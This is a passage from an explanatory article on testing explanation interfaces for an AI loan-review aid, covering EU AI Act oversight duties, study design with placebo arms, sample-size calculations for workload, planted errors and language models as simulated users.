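A reviewer's workload may rise because the chart is cluttered, or because the reviewer has noticed that two income figures don't match and is working out why. A system that cuts the explanation in both cases will, in the second, remove information just when the reviewer has found a use for it.

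The other difficulty is that the proposal recommends corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations "to recover trust" when the AI is performing badly. If the AI really is performing badly, trust should fall, and a reassuring message would make calibration worse. An adaptive system needs to help users distinguish the AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, and their ability to do this is much harder to estimate from heartbeat data than their level of trust.

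A bank could start more simply by adapting the aid to the length of the queue, which needs no sensors. On a busy afternoon, the aid could offer the link only on the least certain applications. The reviewer would need to know about this, or they might take a missing link as a good sign.

### Naming principles and testing them

Designers can get ideas for all these choices from the people who will use the system. For *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) watched 16 doctors and pharmacists screen prescriptions with a mock AI, then worked with eight other doctors on improvements. They proposed five principles: engage users, challenge their habits, guide their attention, add friction, and support training and learning. The team did not test whether interfaces built this way improve decisions. The principles can also conflict when there is a fixed limit on workload,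 since friction takes up time that guided attention saves.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these design choices legal duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, so the duties would probably cover the loan aid.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. For the loan aid, this could include how performance differs between salaried and self-employed applicants.

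The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
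- intervene or stop the system safely.

Neither article applies yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the trade federation Leaseurope notes, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

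The two articles don't mention workload, and they don't set a minimum time for a check or a required level of discrimination. A bank could warn its reviewers about automation bias and give them an override button, but still allow them only three minutes for an application that takes almost six to read and check with the chart. It is unclear whether that would count as effective oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems because it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In this example, the bank decides how many applications each reviewer gets, even though the provider may have built the chart.

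## How to test an explanation interface

The AI Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't say how to test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias. Or the auditor could run a trial in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and see which errors they detect and override. The checklist costs less and takes less expertise, but a bank could tick every item with an interface that makes its reviewers worse at overseeing the system. Only a trial can show that the interface fails, though it is unclear how often a bank should repeat one, for instance after software updates.

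### The 0.7 percent figure

Few papers on explainable AI report a trial with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at their figure as follows:

1. They searched the Scopus database for papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, and found 18,254.
2. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment".
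3. They read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested their explanations on people.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7 percent. The true share is almost certainly higher, because this method counts the other 18,001 papers, which nobody read, as having no human test. The search phrases also left out "user study", a very common name for such a test. A later review, described in *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, included 229 experiments with human participants, nearly twice the 128 counted here. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which evaluated explanations with users.

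They point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure to only 7 percent. So "fewer than 1 percent" is too precise, but on any of these counts most papers don't test their explanations on people. Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether people found the output explainable.

### Guessing the model's output

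Researchers who do recruit people often give them a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one. A popular choice is to show people a case and an explanation and ask them to guess the model's output, because someone who understands a model should be able to predict it. But a loan reviewer can already see the model's recommendation on the screen and has to judge whether it is right.

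Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from the guessing task carry over to real decisions. People saw photos of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75 percent of the time and explained its answers with either photos of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group of 183 people guessed what the AI would answer, while another group of 65 saw the AI's answer and explanation and made their own decision.

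| | Guessing the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar meals (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient list (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |

When the AI was wrong, people making decisions were right 63 percent of the time when shown similar meals and 48 percent of the time when shown the ingredient list. A design team that relied on these people's ratings would have chosen the ingredient list, even though it helped people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. A team that used the guessing task would have chosen the better display, but only by luck, since people guessed equally well with both.

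Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the guessing task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. They also had 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the guessing task. Talking through the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way to observe users, can change the result, although 11 people are too few to be sure.

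### Three arms and a placebo

The bank's study needs at least three conditions: reviewers working alone, reviewers with recommendations, and reviewers with recommendations and explanations. The bank can use old applications to work out how accurate the aid is without a reviewer.

Without a middle arm, in which people see the recommendation but not the explanation, a study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise an influential study of five anaesthetists for omitting this arm. The anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with an explained risk score than without any aid, but the study did not test the score without the explanation.

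In the decision experiment with meals, people got 46 percent right alone, 68 percent with recommendations, and 74 percent with both recommendations and explanations. Explanations added 6 percentage points, but they would have seemed to add 28 without the group that saw only recommendations. Even the 6 points are uncertain, because that group had only 19 people and the analysis appears to have treated each answer as if it came from a different person. People with explanations also did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have given 75 percent.

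Amarasinghe and colleagues tested all three arms with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed card payments to an online shop. They also added two placebo arms, in which the "explanation" listed random facts or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Revenue lost is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the shop, with missed fraud counting more than blocked customers.

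| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and real explanation (three methods) | 9.7% to 11.6% | 58 to 67 |
| Data, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 |

The real explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and the placebo explanations did about as well. But a satisfaction survey would have made the real explanations look successful, because analysts said they were sure of 27 to 36 percent of their decisions with them, compared with 24 percent with the score alone.

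An earlier study with the same analysts concluded that explanations improved accuracy, but half of the payments in that study were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in real work. Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is that rare, because approving every payment would be correct about 85 percent of the time, which is more often than the analysts were in any arm.

With only three analysts, the newer study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also went through the arms in stages, so practice may explain some of the differences. They took 67 seconds per decision with the first kind of explanation but 56 with the random explanations near the end, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations. The bank should vary the order of the arms between reviewers.

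### Users, working conditions and time

Participants should be people who do the job. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 healthcare papers in full. They excluded 84 that had no user study and another 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background judging predictions of breast cancer.

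Laypeople can be acceptable substitutes for experts if researchers give a reason and design the task around them. Because experts are expensive and hard to recruit, Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, taught laypeople the symptoms of an invented disease that affects creatures made of blocks. Such a task can show how people in general respond to advice, but not how a radiologist reads a scan.

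Johnson's experiment also suggests that a test needs realistic consequences. Some of the 52 participants learned that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a larger bonus. They spent longer than the other participants on each case with the AI's advice, but they also accepted more of its wrong advice. A practice session in which mistakes have no consequences might therefore make reviewers seem better at rejecting wrong advice than they are.

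The workload has to be realistic too. In the 1993 flying experiment, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do, so a test without competing tasks would not have revealed the problem. The bank's reviewers should have the usual 300 minutes to review the usual 100 applications while answering the usual phone calls.

Participants in the meal decision experiment finished in about ten minutes, but a reviewer may use an interface for years. A study of several weeks would give reviewers time to see the aid fail, change how often they check it, and perhaps stop reading the explanations. The bank could compare the first and last weeks, and could also introduce a type of loan on which the aid is less accurate to see whether reviewers notice and check more.

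If every reviewer works in all three arms, the bank can compare each person's results across arms, which takes far fewer people than comparing separate groups. But what reviewers learn in one arm carries over to the next. A reviewer who has learned from the explanations that the aid ignores seasonal income will still know this when the explanations are gone, so the explanations will look less useful than they were.

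### An acceptance rule

Before the study starts, the bank should write down what would count as a pass. One possible rule is that, compared with recommendations alone, explanations must meet three requirements:

- Decisions improve.
- Discrimination does not fall.
- Workload rises by less than a set margin.

The explanations in the earlier loan example would fail, because they reduced discrimination even though they raised accuracy.

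For workload, it is not enough to find "no significant increase", because a small study will rarely find one. Suppose the differences between each person's two NASA-TLX scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 people, an average rise of almost 7 points would still not be significant. The bank should instead assume that explanations add at least 5 points, and pass them only if the data rule this out. The number of people needed is roughly

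n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 15 / 5)² ≈ 56

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5 percent test, so an interface that really adds 5 points has a 5 percent chance of passing. The 0.842 comes from 80 percent power, so an interface that adds nothing has an 80 percent chance of passing. With 56 people, the average rise in the study must be below about 1.7 points to pass.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

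| Margin | Standard deviation | True rise | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 56 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 99 |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 155 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 14 |

The bank should estimate the standard deviation in a pilot study, but 15 is a reasonable first guess. In *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 54 people rated different versions of an email task, and the significance level reported for one comparison implies a standard deviation below about 13.

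The margin is a judgement, and no formula can supply it. A five-point rise in the unweighted score could mean that all six ratings rise by 5 or that one rises by 30, and reviewers might experience these two cases very differently. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured people's use of an AI tool by how much they bid for it, and set a margin of five cents based on pilot data and the researchers' sense of what would matter in practice.

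The known problems with NASA-TLX matter more here than in an ordinary study, because every interface would pass if the questionnaire failed to detect added workload. As a safeguard, reviewers could also rate a deliberately cluttered version of the display. If they don't rate its workload higher, a pass for the real display is weak evidence that its workload is acceptable. The bank should set a separate limit on minutes per application.

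Discrimination also needs a margin, because no study can prove that it hasn't fallen at all. The bank might tolerate a fall of up to 5 percentage points. If a good interface has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each of the three requirements, it has only a 51 percent chance of meeting all three. Raising that to 80 percent requires about a 93 percent chance on each, and the workload comparison then needs 87 people.

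### Rare errors and planted ones

To measure discrimination, the bank needs cases where the aid's recommendation is wrong, and a good aid produces few of them. Suppose 56 reviewers each decide 100 applications per arm and follow half of the wrong recommendations. Assuming every decision is independent, the last column below shows roughly how much the difference in that rate between two arms could shift by chance.

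| Aid's error rate | Wrong recommendations per arm | Uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 | ±4 points |
| 5% | 280 | ±8 points |
| 1% | 56 | ±19 points |

The study can barely detect a 5-point fall in discrimination when the error rate is 20 percent, and it can't when the rate is 1 percent. At 1 percent, each reviewer would have to decide 2,000 applications per arm to see as many errors as at 20 percent, which would take 20 full working days.

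The bank could raise the error rate for the study, but the study would then probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people found a smaller share of targets when targets appeared in, for example, 2 percent of images instead of 50 percent.

A compromise is to plant a few known errors among real recommendations. Many airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, this gives screeners regular feedback and lets airports measure the screeners' performance. The bank would have to plant its errors in applications it has already decided, or correct them before any decision goes out, so that no applicant is harmed.

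Planted errors also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with more frequent Ts and gave feedback on those, students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Follow-up experiments suggest that students improved because Ts seemed more common, and that planting helps mainly with targets that resemble the planted ones.

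The bank should expect reviewers to catch more errors during a study with planted errors than they would without them, even though reading loan files is very different from looking for letters. It could plant so few errors over many weeks that the overall error rate hardly changes. Or it could keep planting them after the study, so that the study matches ordinary work and reviewers keep any benefit. In either case, the planted errors should resemble the aid's real ones.

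### Simulated users

These tests take so much of the reviewers' time that the bank might want to use language models as stand-ins. Kuo and colleagues tested whether a model can predict people's NASA-TLX scores. They had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of their task, a version in which the task itself was more complex, and a version in which it was presented less clearly, such as a shop that showed product names only when the cursor was over them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same tasks in the role of a human user and then gave its own ratings.

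The forecasts correlated with people's ratings at up to 0.83, but this is weak evidence that they can distinguish good designs from bad ones. The correlation covers averages for all six scales, and tasks at a screen usually get low ratings for physical demand and higher ones for mental demand. Forecasts that reproduced only this pattern could correlate well with the ratings even if they were identical for every design.

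The table gives the overall scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Rated by | Basic | More complex | Worse presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48.0 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
| Email | Model | 9.5 | 15.4 | 18.6 |
| Website | People | 20.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Website | Model | 19.8 | 30.8 | 25.1 |
| Chatbot | People | 46.1 | 57.5 | 52.4 |
| Chatbot | Model | 17.0 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

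The model always rated the harder versions as more demanding than the basic one, as people did. But on the website, people rated the worse presentation as more demanding than the extra complexity, while the model rated the extra complexity higher. The order was also reversed for email, though the difference in people's ratings could be chance. The size of the model's increases was also unreliable. The badly presented email task raised people's scores by 3.4 points and the model's by 9.1, so a test that used the model's scores with a 5-point margin would reject a design that people found acceptable.

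Kuo and colleagues propose using forecasts to improve prototypes before people try them, not to replace user studies. The results support that limited use. The bank could use a forecast as a warning that a new version of its chart is harder to use than the old one, but not to get the workload figure for the acceptance rule or to choose reliably between two new charts.

Simulated users have similar limits when researchers use them to compare explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 models take part in adapted versions of five published studies and checked whether they ranked the conditions as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65 overall and 0.67 for the study of reliance. However, the reliance study had only three conditions to rank, and nine of the 14 models scored 0.5, which a random ranking would equal or beat half the time. It also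 had no condition with advice alone, so it couldn't show what the explanations added. Kenny and colleagues, too, expect simulations to complement user testing, not replace it.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) recommends using simulations to find flaws in a planned study and choose which designs to test, but not to replace people in the final test. It cites a comparison in which models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. That would be a serious problem for a rule that depends on showing little increase in workload.

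They do think simulated ratings can be used in a final test if researchers also collect ratings from people and use them to correct the model's errors statistically. The bank might then need fewer reviewers for the same precision, but the reduction would be small if the model's ratings followed the reviewers' ratings as loosely as they followed people's ratings on the website.
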